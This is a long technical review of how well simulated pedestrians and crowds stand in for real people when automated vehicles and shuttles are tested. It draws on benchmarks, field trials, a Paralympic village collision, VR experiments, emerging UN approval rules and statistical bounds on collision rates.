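Montali and colleagues do not say how many scenes come from car parks, plazas or unmarked streets, but Ahmadi and colleagues show at least one from a car park. In that scene, the AV always stayed parked under the original SMART model. It drove forward or turned only after the researchers trained a version that accepts a destination. A large dataset can therefore include a car park but contain little evidence of how people and cars negotiate there.

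The scoring has the same bias towards ordinary roads. Measures of leaving the driveable area, distance to the road edge and red-light violations make up 35% of the weight. In an unmarked square the whole surface may count as driveable, so most of this part of the score would not depend on how people there behave towards one another.

Eight seconds is also short for a negotiation. In the virtual reality experiment with participants from Saarbrücken and Tokyo, the median wait before crossing was longer than eight seconds in both cities. A simulation that stops at that point cannot show whether a simulated pedestrian loses patience as real people do.

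The histogram method itself does not depend on roads, however. With enough recordings from a shared space, researchers could drop the measures for road edges and traffic lights and score PET, changes of direction and who went first. This would come close to comparing the proportions of real and simulated people who run or stop, a comparison the Grenoble model lacked. A model could also learn general movement from Waymo's data and then train on a smaller set of shared-space recordings, though none of the leading teams has tested this.

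### When the car drives differently

An AV developer needs simulated people who respond sensibly to new driving software. Waymo's rules require one model for the AV and a separate one for everybody else, so that the company could in principle replace the AV model with its latest software. But the entrant supplies both models, and an entry scores higher if its simulated AV drives like the recorded one. The simulated pedestrians therefore mostly meet a car that behaves much as the real car did.

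Montali and colleagues suggested testing entries with AV software that the entrants do not control. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues did something similar with recordings from nuPlan, a test for driving software. When the simulator AutoWorld controlled every vehicle, its collision rate was 8.14%. When an outside program drove the AV, the rate of collisions with the AV was 10.48% with a rule-based program and 13.05% with a learned one. The rates of collisions among the other road users were 8.93% and 11.32%, respectively. Nexus, a rival simulator, did much worse, with rates of 34.51% and 38.29% for collisions with the AV.

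AutoWorld thus works fairly well with an unfamiliar driver. But these figures measure only whether the simulated road users kept clear of the car, not whether real people would have reacted the same way. Researchers cannot check this against the recordings, because each one shows only how people responded to what the car actually did. If the car slowed down, for example, the recording does not show what a pedestrian would have done had it kept going.

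One advantage of Waymo's recordings over those from Hamburg is that they show people around an AV. However, some of those people may have been responding to somebody in the driver's seat.

### Rare and dangerous behaviour

Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset contains few examples of unusual and dangerous driving. Several entrants in 2023 also designed their models to avoid collisions, which made the simulated traffic safer than real traffic, where some drivers are distracted. One team discarded any complete simulated future that contained a collision. Montali and colleagues point out that this can hide collisions that the AV caused, which a safety test should find.

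The scoring formula can favour simulated road users that are too careful. Suppose that in scenes with one scored pedestrian, that person is hit in one recording out of 100. A model in which nobody is ever hit averages 0.987 on the collision measure, while a model that reproduces the true rate averages 0.977. The first model does very badly in the one scene with a collision but scores slightly higher in each of the other 99. The difference shrinks when a scene has several scored road users.

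The leading models produce more collisions than occur in real traffic. But a simulated pedestrian who drifts into a car because of accumulated errors is not a substitute for a real one who steps in front of a car while looking at a phone.

The rules also leave out a common danger: anyone who comes into view after the simulation begins, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked van three seconds later. Montali and colleagues planned to add such arrivals in a later version, but the current rules still exclude them. In a companion contest in 2025, described in Waymo's *Scenario Generation*, entrants generated whole scenes, including everyone's past movement, instead of continuing recorded ones.

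A developer can also make simulated road users behave dangerously on purpose. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues steered one simulated road user towards the AV and caused a collision in 41.84% of attempts. Like the Leeds jaywalkers, such road users help developers to find failures but not to estimate risk.

Making a model steerable can reduce its realism. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) presents a steerable model that scored 0.7145, and notes that models without such controls dominate the top of the ranking. Ahmadi and colleagues lost much less realism when they gave their road users destinations. The share that failed to reach them fell from 16.6% to 9.2%, while the realism score fell only from 0.7830 to 0.7819. Destinations give developers limited control, though, because they can send a pedestrian across a square but can't make her misjudge the speed of a car on the way.

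### Generated test worlds

The benchmark represents people and cars as moving boxes on a map. Waymo (2026) has since announced the Waymo World Model, which generates what the vehicle's cameras and lidar would detect as it drives. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large collection of videos and generates interactive three-dimensional scenes.

Engineers can control the system in three ways. They can change how the vehicle drives, for example to check whether it could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. They can rearrange the road, the signals and the other road users. They can also describe a scene in words, including its weather and time of day. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. The system can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation, so a developer could in principle start with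 footage of a real square.

This addresses one weakness of the recordings, because engineers no longer have to wait for a rare event to happen in front of a car. It also tests whether the vehicle can recognise an unusual pedestrian, which a simulation that shows road users as boxes cannot do. But Waymo's announcement gives examples and no measurements of how closely the generated pedestrians behave like real ones. When engineers use the layout controls to decide what other road users do, the test depends on their assumptions about people, however realistic the images look. If the model generates the behaviour instead, somebody still has to check whether a pedestrian in an unmarked square waits, crosses or walks round the car about as often as real people do.

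## Shuttles among real pedestrians

Checking simulated pedestrians against real ones requires recordings of real encounters, and few of these involve AVs. Michelaraki, Orfanou and colleagues found in *A Literature Review on Techniques for Describing and Modelling the Interaction* that most studies of pedestrians and AVs rely on simulated data, driving simulators or virtual reality. Trials of automated shuttles in public places provide some of the missing real-world data. They point to differences between simulations and real streets in how people move, how their behaviour changes once they expect the vehicle to yield, what the sensors detect and how the vehicle brakes.

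### How people moved around the CityMobil2 shuttles

Between 2014 and 2016, the CityMobil2 project ran small shuttles without steering wheels in La Rochelle, in western France, and Trikala, in central Greece. The La Rochelle shuttles mostly drove through a wide shared space, while those in Trikala mostly had a marked lane to themselves. Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues analysed about 23 hours of the project's video in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (2019). Observations from the project also informed the Grenoble model.

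Coders logged an interaction whenever somebody entered the shuttle's path within about 5 m of it, or stopped or changed course because of it. They found 633 interactions, of which 516 fitted five categories:

| What the other road user did | La Rochelle | Trikala |
|---|---|---|
| Passed alongside the shuttle | 140 (57%) | 85 (31%) |
| Crossed in front of it | 61 (25%) | 125 (46%) |
| Changed path | 27 (11%) | 36 (13%) |
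| Stopped to let it pass | 15 (6%) | 22 (8%) |
| "Tested" it | 2 (1%) | 3 (1%) |

In La Rochelle, more than half of the encounters involved someone passing alongside the shuttle. The COMMOTIONS and Aalto pedestrians move only along a crossing, so a test that used them would leave out the most common kind of encounter there. But the percentages include only people who came close or visibly reacted. Madigan and colleagues suggest that groups in La Rochelle may have avoided the shuttle's route altogether, in which case they would not have been counted.

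Cyclists kept less distance than pedestrians. In La Rochelle, cyclists passed alongside the shuttle in 37 of 49 interactions and changed path only once. Pedestrians passed alongside it in 100 of 185. On narrow stretches in both towns, cyclists rode close beside the shuttle instead of waiting for it to pass. A vehicle tested only among pedestrians, as in the Clausthal simulator, would not encounter this behavior.

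In recordings of people around a human-driven electric car in Sydney, Wang and colleagues found that people walking together usually moved to the same side. Someone left their friends to change path in only two of 304 interactions. This fits the Grenoble model, in which groups stay together, better than the Clausthal model, in which they split. But the Sydney car was slow, and groups may split more often when they cross a busy street like the one in Hamburg.

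Unfamiliar priority rules also changed how people behaved. In Trikala, the shuttle had priority at every junction and did not have to obey the traffic lights. People stopped for it nine times at zebra crossings, where they should have had priority. Madigan and colleagues would have expected about three stops there if location made no difference. A simulated pedestrian who knows the rules perfectly would not show this confusion.

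### A near miss every 100 minutes

The coders judged 14 encounters to be near misses, about one every 100 minutes. Madigan and colleagues give a rate of roughly one every three hours, which does not match their totals. One near miss involved a vehicle reversing out of a garage, and the other 13 involved pedestrians or cyclists. In La Rochelle, a woman who had been sitting on the kerb stood up and stepped in front of the shuttle. Another woman, who was pushing a pram with her back to the shuttle, took longer than the people around her to get out of the way. In Trikala, an older man sped up and ran across.

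Video software then measured how close each encounter was. Madigan and colleagues call this measure time to collision, but their figures equal the distance to the other road user divided by the shuttle's speed, which is closer to time to arrival (TTA). The values ranged from 0.67 to 1.82 seconds.

A developer could use such counts to validate a simulated crowd. If a simulation of the La Rochelle route produced one near miss a week, its pedestrians would probably be too careful. This check is loose, however, because La Rochelle had only five near misses in 10.75 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one every six and a half hours to one every 55 minutes. The counts are also too small to show whether the shared space was safer than Trikala's marked lane, which had nine near misses in 12.55 hours.

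### The collision in the Paralympic village

On 26 August 2021, an automated Toyota e-Palette shuttle in the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo athlete. His cuts and bruises forced him to miss his event, according to Insurance Journal's *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* (2021).

Toyota (2021) published its analysis four days after the collision. The e-Palette was turning right at a junction without signals when it detected a person and stopped. The operator on board judged it safe to continue and restarted the vehicle, then began to slow it by hand. The sensors detected a pedestrian coming towards the junction and triggered the automatic brakes, and the operator also applied the emergency brakes. The vehicle hit Kitazono, who was walking alone, before it stopped.

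Toyota's chief executive, Akio Toyoda, said the vehicle was moving at about 1 or 2 km/h, according to The Drive. At 2 km/h, a vehicle that brakes at 3 m/s² stops within about 5 cm, and a half-second delay adds 28 cm. If Toyoda meant the speed before braking, Kitazono was almost touching the vehicle when the brakes came on. If he meant the speed at impact, the vehicle may have been going faster when it detected Kitazono. Toyota's analysis doesn't include the distances or times needed to tell which speed he meant.

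Toyota concluded that pedestrians, operators and guides could not ensure safety at such a junction on their own and had to work together. Only two guides had been watching the junction, and they had no adequate way of coordinating with the operators. Before the service resumed on 31 August, Toyota and the organisers made several changes:

- Operators took over acceleration, braking and stopping.
- The vehicles got louder warning sounds and more crew.
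- The number of guides at junctions rose from six to more than 20, with separate guides for vehicles and pedestrians.
- The guides began to direct traffic in place of signals.
- The organisers planned to remind team leaders of the rules for moving around the village.

Most of these changes concern people and procedures that a simulation of the driving software would normally leave out. A simulated test of the software at this junction would not have covered an operator deciding to restart the vehicle or two guides trying to watch everyone. Toyoda said the collision showed that automated vehicles are "not yet realistic for normal roads", according to BusinessLIVE's *Toyota ends use of self-driving car in Olympic Village* (2021). But one collision involving both software and an operator is weak evidence about automated driving in general.

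### What the sensors detect

Many simulations give the driving software everyone's exact position, as SUMMIT does for its planner. Real sensors can miss people, as the test car's did in Nantes, or detect them too late for the vehicle to stop, as the e-Palette's did with Kitazono.

Sensors can also report an obstacle where there is none. Madigan and colleagues mention that the CityMobil2 shuttles sometimes stopped for no apparent reason. They don't identify the cause, but false detections are one possibility. A simulation with perfect detection has no such stops, so it cannot show how people react when a shuttle stops, then starts again just as they step forward.

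Several of the near misses in La Rochelle and Trikala happened at corners where the shuttle was turning right and the view of pedestrians from the shuttle may not have been clear. Two happened at dusk. A simulated square without the walls, parked vans and evening light would make these encounters easier than they were.

A developer can add missed and late detections to a simulation, but needs to know how often they happen. The method Spalanzani described, which inserts virtual objects into a real car's laser-scanner data, preserves the scanner's errors about the real surroundings. But it can't show whether the scanner would have detected a real person where a virtual one was placed.

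### How the vehicle brakes

Small delays in braking matter a great deal at short distances. In the closest of the La Rochelle near misses, young people at a corner were slow to move while the shuttle was 2.2 m away and travelling at 3.3 m/s, or 12 km/h. The braking it would have needed to stop in that distance depends on how quickly it reacted:

| Delay before braking | Braking needed to stop in time |
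|---|---|
| None | 2.5 m/s² |
| 0.25 s | 4.0 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 10 m/s² |

Without a delay, the shuttle could stop by braking at the Leeds researchers' comfort limit. With a half-second delay, it would need to brake harder than tyres normally allow on a dry road. CARLA's synchronous mode leaves out any delay caused by slow computing unless the developer adds it back. Real brakes also take time to build up force, and a wet surface or a full load of passengers can lengthen the stop. A developer can measure most of this on a test track without pedestrians, so braking is the easiest of the four gaps to close.

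Braking also influences what pedestrians do, because they use it to judge whether a vehicle will yield. In July and August 2026, researchers from Chemnitz University of Technology and Technische Universität Berlin studied this with an automated shuttle on a campus in Chemnitz. Their preliminary results appear in *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), an announcement on the German science news service idw. In one study, the researchers varied how the shuttle braked and where it stopped, and both substantially affected how people experienced the encounter.

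In another study, the shuttle approached at different speeds and appeared to be driving itself, driven by someone on board, or driven remotely. At higher speeds, people felt slightly less safe and comfortable but found the encounter more efficient. Who or what seemed to be driving made no significant difference.

If these results hold up, a simulation needs to reproduce the shuttle's braking accurately even when there is plenty of room to stop. Pedestrians may respond more quickly to a simulated vehicle that slows smoothly and stops well back than to the real one, which might brake late and stop abruptly. But the announcement gives no sample sizes, and the researchers asked people about their experience and whether they intended to cross, which may not predict when they would step in front of a shuttle.

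### Will people learn to exploit a cautious car?

Pedestrians may also behave differently as they get used to AVs. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers, even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or not looking. An AV reliably avoids collisions, so people can safely step out in front of it whenever it has room to stop. Millard-Ball's model suggests that they will, which could slow AVs down so much in cities that fewer people want to use them.

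A hypothetical pedestrian would accept a one-in-a-million chance of being hit to save ten seconds. She waits if she thinks one human driver in 10,000 will fail to brake, but crosses if she thinks an AV fails to brake only once in ten million encounters. Her patience and attitude to risk are the same in both cases, but a model fitted to her behaviour around human drivers would wrongly predict that she waits for the AV.

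This would affect safety as well as delay. If three times as many people step out in front of a shuttle that occasionally fails to brake, the expected number of collisions triples, even though the shuttle drives as it did before.

Early field experiments found little sign of such boldness. For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver in a car-seat costume and filmed 67 people who encountered the car at a crossing and a roundabout on the Stanford University campus. Of the 30 they interviewed, 26 believed that the car was driving itself. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of it. People hesitated mainly when the stopped car started moving again as they were about to cross. The researchers judged that people otherwise crossed normally, but did not film an ordinary car for comparison.

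Later studies with hidden drivers found broadly similar behaviour, with some exceptions. In *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), some pedestrians didn't notice that the vehicle seemed to have no driver, and all of them crossed in front of it. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) describes a field study of 130 people in the Netherlands, in which pedestrians did change their behaviour. For *On face value* (2025), Large, Harvey and colleagues filmed 520 pedestrians around a car that sometimes displayed a face or another signal of its intentions. In a survey with 64 responses, many pedestrians said they still relied on how the vehicle moved.

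These findings do not refute Millard-Ball's argument, which concerns what people will do once they have learned that the vehicle always stops. The studies mostly recorded people's first encounter with a strange vehicle. The same is true of the CityMobil2 videos. Madigan and colleagues note that many people in Trikala had probably encountered the shuttles only once or twice. Only five interactions in the videos involved someone testing the shuttle. In Trikala, two men jumped out in front of it, apparently to see whether it would stop, and a teenage girl stuck out her leg.

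*Wait or cross?* (2026) describes a questionnaire in which 493 people in Australia said they were more likely to make a risky crossing in front of an AV than in front of a human driver. But people don't always do what they say they will, and *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) cites observations in which pedestrians behaved no differently around AVs than around human-driven vehicles.

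People in some cities now regularly encounter robotaxis, but there is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how pedestrians have adapted. *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Changing Lanes, argues that people exploit the cars' caution but does not measure this. No published study seems to have followed the same pedestrians over months of encounters. The campus in Linköping, Sweden, where Flötteröd, Pereira and colleagues collected video of pedestrians and cyclists around a shuttle in regular service, would be a good place for one.

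WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* describes a Waymo car that crept forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, and Waymo's stated aim of making its cars more assertive. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (2024) describes how a journalist recorded Waymo cars repeatedly failing to stop for him at a crossing. People who encounter cars like these may not learn to expect AVs to always yield. However, Waymo (2024) says its cars show pedestrians a symbol when yielding, which could help people learn when it is safe to go first.

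Because nobody knows how far people will adapt, a developer should test a vehicle with several simulated crowds, including one that expects it to stop every time. Some existing models make this fairly easy. A developer could raise a COMMOTIONS pedestrian's estimate of how likely the driver is to give way, or train the Aalto pedestrian among vehicles that always yield. These tests would show whether the vehicle can cope with bolder pedestrians, but not how common they will be.

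### Putting a real person into the simulation

Virtual reality lets researchers replace the pedestrian model with a real person. The participant wears a headset and walks across an empty room. Sensors track their movements, the computer moves their virtual body to match, and the simulated vehicle can react to their position. The person and vehicle can therefore respond to each other in a closed loop without anyone writing rules for how people decide.

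Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Does Another Pedestrian Matter?* to study a shared space. They built a virtual copy of the Marineterrein, an area of Amsterdam with no traffic lights, stop signs or zebra crossings, and recruited 54 people aged 17 to 76. An AV approached from 30 m away at 15 km/h and always stopped 3 m from the participant. The researchers asked people to cross at the last moment they felt safe.

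They varied four things:

- **The path.** The participant crossed either a straight path or one at a T-junction, where the vehicle was turning.
- **Braking.** The vehicle slowed either in stages, to 10 km/h and then to 5 km/h, or directly to 5 km/h when it was 15 m away.
- **Signals.** The vehicle displayed a green pedestrian symbol on its windscreen, projected a green zebra crossing onto the ground, or gave no signal.
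- **Company.** The participant crossed alone or with another participant, who started 4 m away.

Each person did 12 crossings alone, and 50 of them then did six in pairs.

People set off sooner when the vehicle slowed directly to 5 km/h. This agrees with the Chemnitz finding that how a vehicle brakes matters, and here people were physically walking. But early braking also delays the vehicle. A vehicle that always brakes at 2.5 m/s² takes about 7.5 seconds to cover the last 12 m before its stopping point, compared with 4.6 seconds when it slows in stages.

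At the T-junction, people took 0.36 seconds longer to start crossing after they had seen the vehicle. The two signals reduced the time people spent looking at it but had no significant effect on how long they took to decide. Feng and colleagues suggest that this was because the vehicle was slow and never did anything unexpected.

In pairs, the person further from the vehicle looked at it less and at the other person more. That person waited about 0.21 seconds longer for each extra metre between the two people when they decided to cross. Feng and colleagues think the sudden appearance of a companion may have been distracting. Everyone crossed alone first, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of company from that of practice.

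A later experiment from the same university found more cooperation. In *Studying the Interaction between Vulnerable Road Users and Automated Vehicle*, Xu (2025) put 20 pairs into a virtual shared space, either as two pedestrians or as a pedestrian and a cyclist. Pedestrians who crossed together negotiated faster and watched the vehicle less, while having company hardly affected cyclists. A test in which simulated pedestrians each watch the vehicle independently will miss cases where two friends each rely on the other to look.

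The vehicle always yielded in both experiments. By their last crossing, Feng and colleagues' participants had seen it stop up to 17 times, so the recordings might show how quickly people learn to trust it. However, the researchers tried to reduce the effect of learning by randomising the order of the crossings within each block.

Nobody can be hurt in virtual reality, which makes it ethical but is also its main limitation. A participant who misjudges a gap walks through an image of a car, so people may accept gaps that they would refuse on a real street. Some may instead be more cautious because the headset makes distances harder to judge. One participant in the Marineterrein experiment was unsure what the vehicle would do and ran to the other side, so the danger can feel real. But participants rated the realism at only 3.68 out of 5 on average. Large and colleagues add that people in a laboratory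 lack many of the motives that affect real crossings, such as being late.

Virtual reality is therefore better for finding out which of two braking styles makes people set off sooner, and worse for measuring how small a gap they would accept in front of a real shuttle. A model calibrated on virtual crossings still needs to be validated against crossings on real streets.

### Blind people, children and wheelchair users

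The people most at risk in a shared space are often missing from the models and the experiments behind them. All the participants in the two virtual reality experiments had normal or corrected vision and normal mobility. The pedestrians in the experiment that validated COMMOTIONS were all young adults. In the CityMobil2 study, the coders recorded people's apparent age and sex but not whether they used a cane or a wheelchair.

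Removing a simulated pedestrian's field of view in the Grenoble model would not be enough to represent a blind person, because the simulated pedestrian would still hear a quiet electric shuttle at close range and know exactly where it was. The e-Palette collision shows that a real person may not, and Toyota responded partly by making its vehicles louder. Blind pedestrians also can't use visual signals such as Waymo's yielding symbol or a projected zebra crossing. Virtual reality headsets rely mainly on vision too, so an experiment with blind participants would have to reproduce the sounds of the street accurately.

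Children are nearly as scarce, with only eight of the categorised CityMobil2 interactions involving someone who looked younger than 13. All six in La Rochelle passed close alongside the shuttle. Six cases are too few to draw conclusions from, but they are a good reason to collect more. The "childlike" option that Jan and colleagues built only makes some simulated people ignore vehicles. Real children may also chase a ball, stop halfway, or follow a parent without looking, and a parked car can hide them completely.

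Wheelchair users cannot sidestep, and many cannot speed up suddenly. The simulated pedestrians from Grenoble and Aalto can run or step back, so slowing them down would not make them move like wheelchair users. GAMMA is a better starting point because it already calculates which movements are physically possible for each kind of road user. A developer could add the movements possible in a manual or powered wheelchair, but would still need recordings of wheelchair users to learn when they wait and when they go.

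Wang and colleagues cite research in which people with impaired vision or mobility worried about whether others would respect their priority in shared spaces. If these people avoid shared spaces for that reason, few of them will appear in recordings made there, and models fitted to those recordings will reflect little of their behavior.

The problem would barely show in a model's average displacement error (ADE). If one person in 100 in a square is blind or uses a wheelchair, misplacing every one of them by an extra 3 m would raise the ADE by only 3 cm. To detect it, developers would have to record enough people from each of these groups and report the results for each group separately.

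## What approval rules ask of a virtual test, and what a clean result proves

A manufacturer that leaves blind people, children and wheelchair users out of its simulated crowd can still report a collision-free test. Whether that result helps get the vehicle onto the street depends on the approving authority. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that sets international vehicle standards, approved regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. They call for evidence from virtual, track and road tests, and manufacturers must show that the test environments are credible. But they don't prescribe a fixed set of tests, so manufacturers and authorities have to judge how much a collision-free simulation proves.

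### Two rules, and when they apply

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that the European Union, Japan and South Korea follow. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether to turn this template into law. The two regulations share a technical foundation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Covington.

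After the June vote on Regulation No. 185, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July 2026. They have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 in every member country that has not opted out.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has no comparable date. Once the forum has voted for such a regulation, each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of it, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. NHTSA is also consulting on voluntary guidance until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The site's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that China's representative said in January 2026 that the country's own regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

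EU approval law, published on EUR-Lex, already sets criteria for judging results from "virtual toolchains". A toolchain is the simulator together with its models of the vehicle, the sensors and other road users.

### An argument instead of a driving test

Under both UN rules, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer does this in a safety case, which sets out claims about the vehicle and the arguments and evidence for them. One claim might be that a shuttle gives way to people who cross its path diagonally. The evidence could include simulated crossings, a moving dummy on a test track and a supervised trial in a real square. Regulators then audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, as Inside Global Tech explains.

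Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group that drafted the rules, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the manufacturer's system for managing safety, and monitoring once the vehicle is in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) reprints the session report.

A safety case can cover any place where the vehicle will drive, including shared spaces. A fixed list of test encounters would probably consist mostly of ordinary crossings, and manufacturers could tune their vehicles to pass it. But two manufacturers can support the same claim with very different simulated crowds, so the authority needs enough expertise to notice when a crowd gets out of the way too readily.

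Officials are still working on the details. A British paper from September 2026 lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lack specific provisions for assessment, and a European Commission paper lists testing and credibility questions for a second phase of work. GlobalAutoRegs, which summarises both papers, gives January 2029 as the deadline for the second phase's draft proposals.

Two proposals from 2026 would matter for pedestrian models. One would make manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) and a related GlobalAutoRegs entry. A manufacturer using the Grenoble model would have to state that its settings came from adults walking around a golf cart. The other proposal, from the engineering body SAE, would let assessors ask for evidence on scenarios the manufacturer had left out, according to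 GlobalAutoRegs. An assessor could ask, for example, what the vehicle does when the pedestrian is blind.

### Qualifying the simulator itself

In autumn 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a method for judging whether a virtual test environment is trustworthy. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the method can support the evidence for approval under Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's own requirements.

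The document qualifies a simulator at three levels: its performance, the process of developing it, and its use. Applied to a pedestrian model, these would raise different questions:

- **Performance.** Do simulated people go first, wait and leave margins as often as real people do?
- **Development.** Did the researchers keep some recordings back for validation, and can they trace each setting to its source?
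- **Use.** Is the manufacturer testing the vehicle in the kind of place, traffic and encounter for which researchers validated the model?

The Clausthal simulator shows why a check on use matters. A manufacturer could present the simulator's fairly good figures from Hamburg, but they would be little help if the vehicle were meant for Dalian, where the simulator did much worse.

Daniel Quirke of the self-driving company Wayve, which contributed to the document, hopes it will be extended to cover the latest simulation methods. It may therefore not yet fully cover newer simulators, perhaps including those that generate whole scenes from learned models. These learned simulators are among the hardest to check, because nobody wrote down the rules their pedestrians follow.

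### Where pedestrians and shared spaces come in

A table in Annex 5 of Regulation No. 185 lists behaviours of pedestrians and cyclists. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts noted in May 2026, when the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, that the table lists animal behaviours in as much detail. Such a list helps in a search for failures, but estimating risk would also require knowing how often each behaviour occurs.

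GlobalAutoRegs' short summaries of the two rules mention neither shared spaces nor a minimum accuracy for pedestrian models. This is only weak evidence about the full texts, since summaries can omit such details. Either way, the rules concern how a vehicle performs within its operational design domain, the conditions its manufacturer designed it for. If those conditions include unmarked squares, the safety case has to cover them.

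But an operational design domain may leave out traffic behaviour, which matters most in a shared space. WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, pointed out in April 2026 that the term does not include a definition of traffic behaviour, and proposed mentioning it separately in guidance on the safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Two squares can have the same speed limit, paving and weather while people in one usually wait for cars and people in the other expect cars to wait. A manufacturer that compared only the physical conditions could wrongly treat evidence from one square as valid for the other.

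Another proposal covers people who may not follow the rules or understand a vehicle's signals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the safety case would have to account for children and animals being less predictable, where relevant. Under such guidance, a manufacturer could hardly rely on the Grenoble simulator alone, because it has no working model of a child.

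The guidance is still a draft, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Experts think urban shuttles may need their own vehicle category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules may therefore change for the vehicles that are most likely to enter a shared space and that supplied much of the evidence about real people around automated vehicles.

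### Three thousand encounters without a collision

Suppose a shuttle gets through 3,000 simulated encounters without hitting anyone. If its true collision rate in the simulation is p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3,000. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 3/3,000 = 1 in 1,000

When a large number of encounters are all clean, three divided by that number gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

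The encounters have to be independent, and a large number of runs does not guarantee that. A developer might create 30 simulated people and run each of them 100 times. If each person always did the same thing, the test would contain only 30 independent encounters, and the upper limit would be 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Random perception errors, like those in COMMOTIONS, make the runs differ, but 30 people still cover only a small part of the variation in a town.

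The encounters must also be new to the software. If the shuttle hits someone on the first attempt, the developer may fix the fault and repeat the same 3,000 encounters until all of them are clean. The final result then shows only that the software can handle those encounters. To use the formula again, the developer needs 3,000 new ones.

The formula does not apply to a search for failures either, because the search selects difficult encounters rather than random ones. Finding no failures in a thorough search may be more reassuring than finding none in 3,000 easy encounters, but it can't be used to calculate a collision rate.

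Even when all these conditions hold, the limit of 1 in 1,000 describes only the simulated population.

### Allowing for the difference from real people

To say anything about real encounters, the developer has to allow for how much they differ from the simulated ones. Total variation distance is one way to measure this. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

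TV(S, R) = max over A of |S(A) − R(A)| = ½ Σ |S(x) − R(x)|

S is the distribution of simulated encounters and R that of real ones. Each x is a complete encounter, including what the person, the sensors and the vehicle do, and A is any set of encounters. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

In this invented example, each encounter falls into one of four kinds:

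| What the pedestrian does | Simulated | Real | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for the shuttle | 50% | 48% | 2 points |
| Walks round it | 30% | 29% | 1 point |
| Crosses in front of it | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| Crosses, then steps back into its path | 0% | 5% | 5 points |

The differences add up to 10 percentage points, and half of that is 5, so the distance is 0.05.

"The shuttle hits somebody" is also an event, so its probability can differ by no more than 0.05 between the simulation and the street:

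real collision rate ≤ simulated collision rate + TV ≤ 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.051

The upper limit for real encounters is therefore 5.1%, or about 1 in 20. This is a worst case, which the shuttle would approach only if almost every encounter that the simulation gets wrong ended in a collision. If real people merely walk a little faster than simulated ones, the distance between the simulation and reality could be large without anyone being in danger. But a clean result alone doesn't show whether the difference is harmless or dangerous.

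### Why more runs don't solve the problem

Running the simulation for longer reduces only the first term:

| Clean simulated encounters | Limit for simulated encounters | Limit for real encounters if TV is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5.0001% |

In the invented example, no simulated person steps back into the shuttle's path, so even three million runs would not test that case. On the street, the shuttle could hit every person who steps back into its path.

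To reduce the second term, the developer has to make the simulation more realistic or obtain better evidence that it already is. That is difficult, partly because broad categories can hide differences. If real people who cross in front of the shuttle leave smaller margins than simulated people do, the four categories in the table will not show it. Dividing encounters more finely can only increase the measured distance or leave it unchanged. A figure of 0.05 from four broad categories is therefore a lower bound on the distance, but the calculation requires an upper bound.

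The number of real recordings limits what researchers can learn about rare behaviour. If the 104 Hamburg encounters were a random sample, a behaviour absent from all of them could still occur in up to 2.8% of encounters, by the same calculation that gave the limit for the shuttle. For the 34 encounters left at the Leeds crossing, the figure is 8.4%. To show that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, researchers would need about 3,000 recordings without it.

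The distance also depends on the vehicle. If new software makes the shuttle brake later, people will react differently, and a comparison made with the old software may no longer apply.

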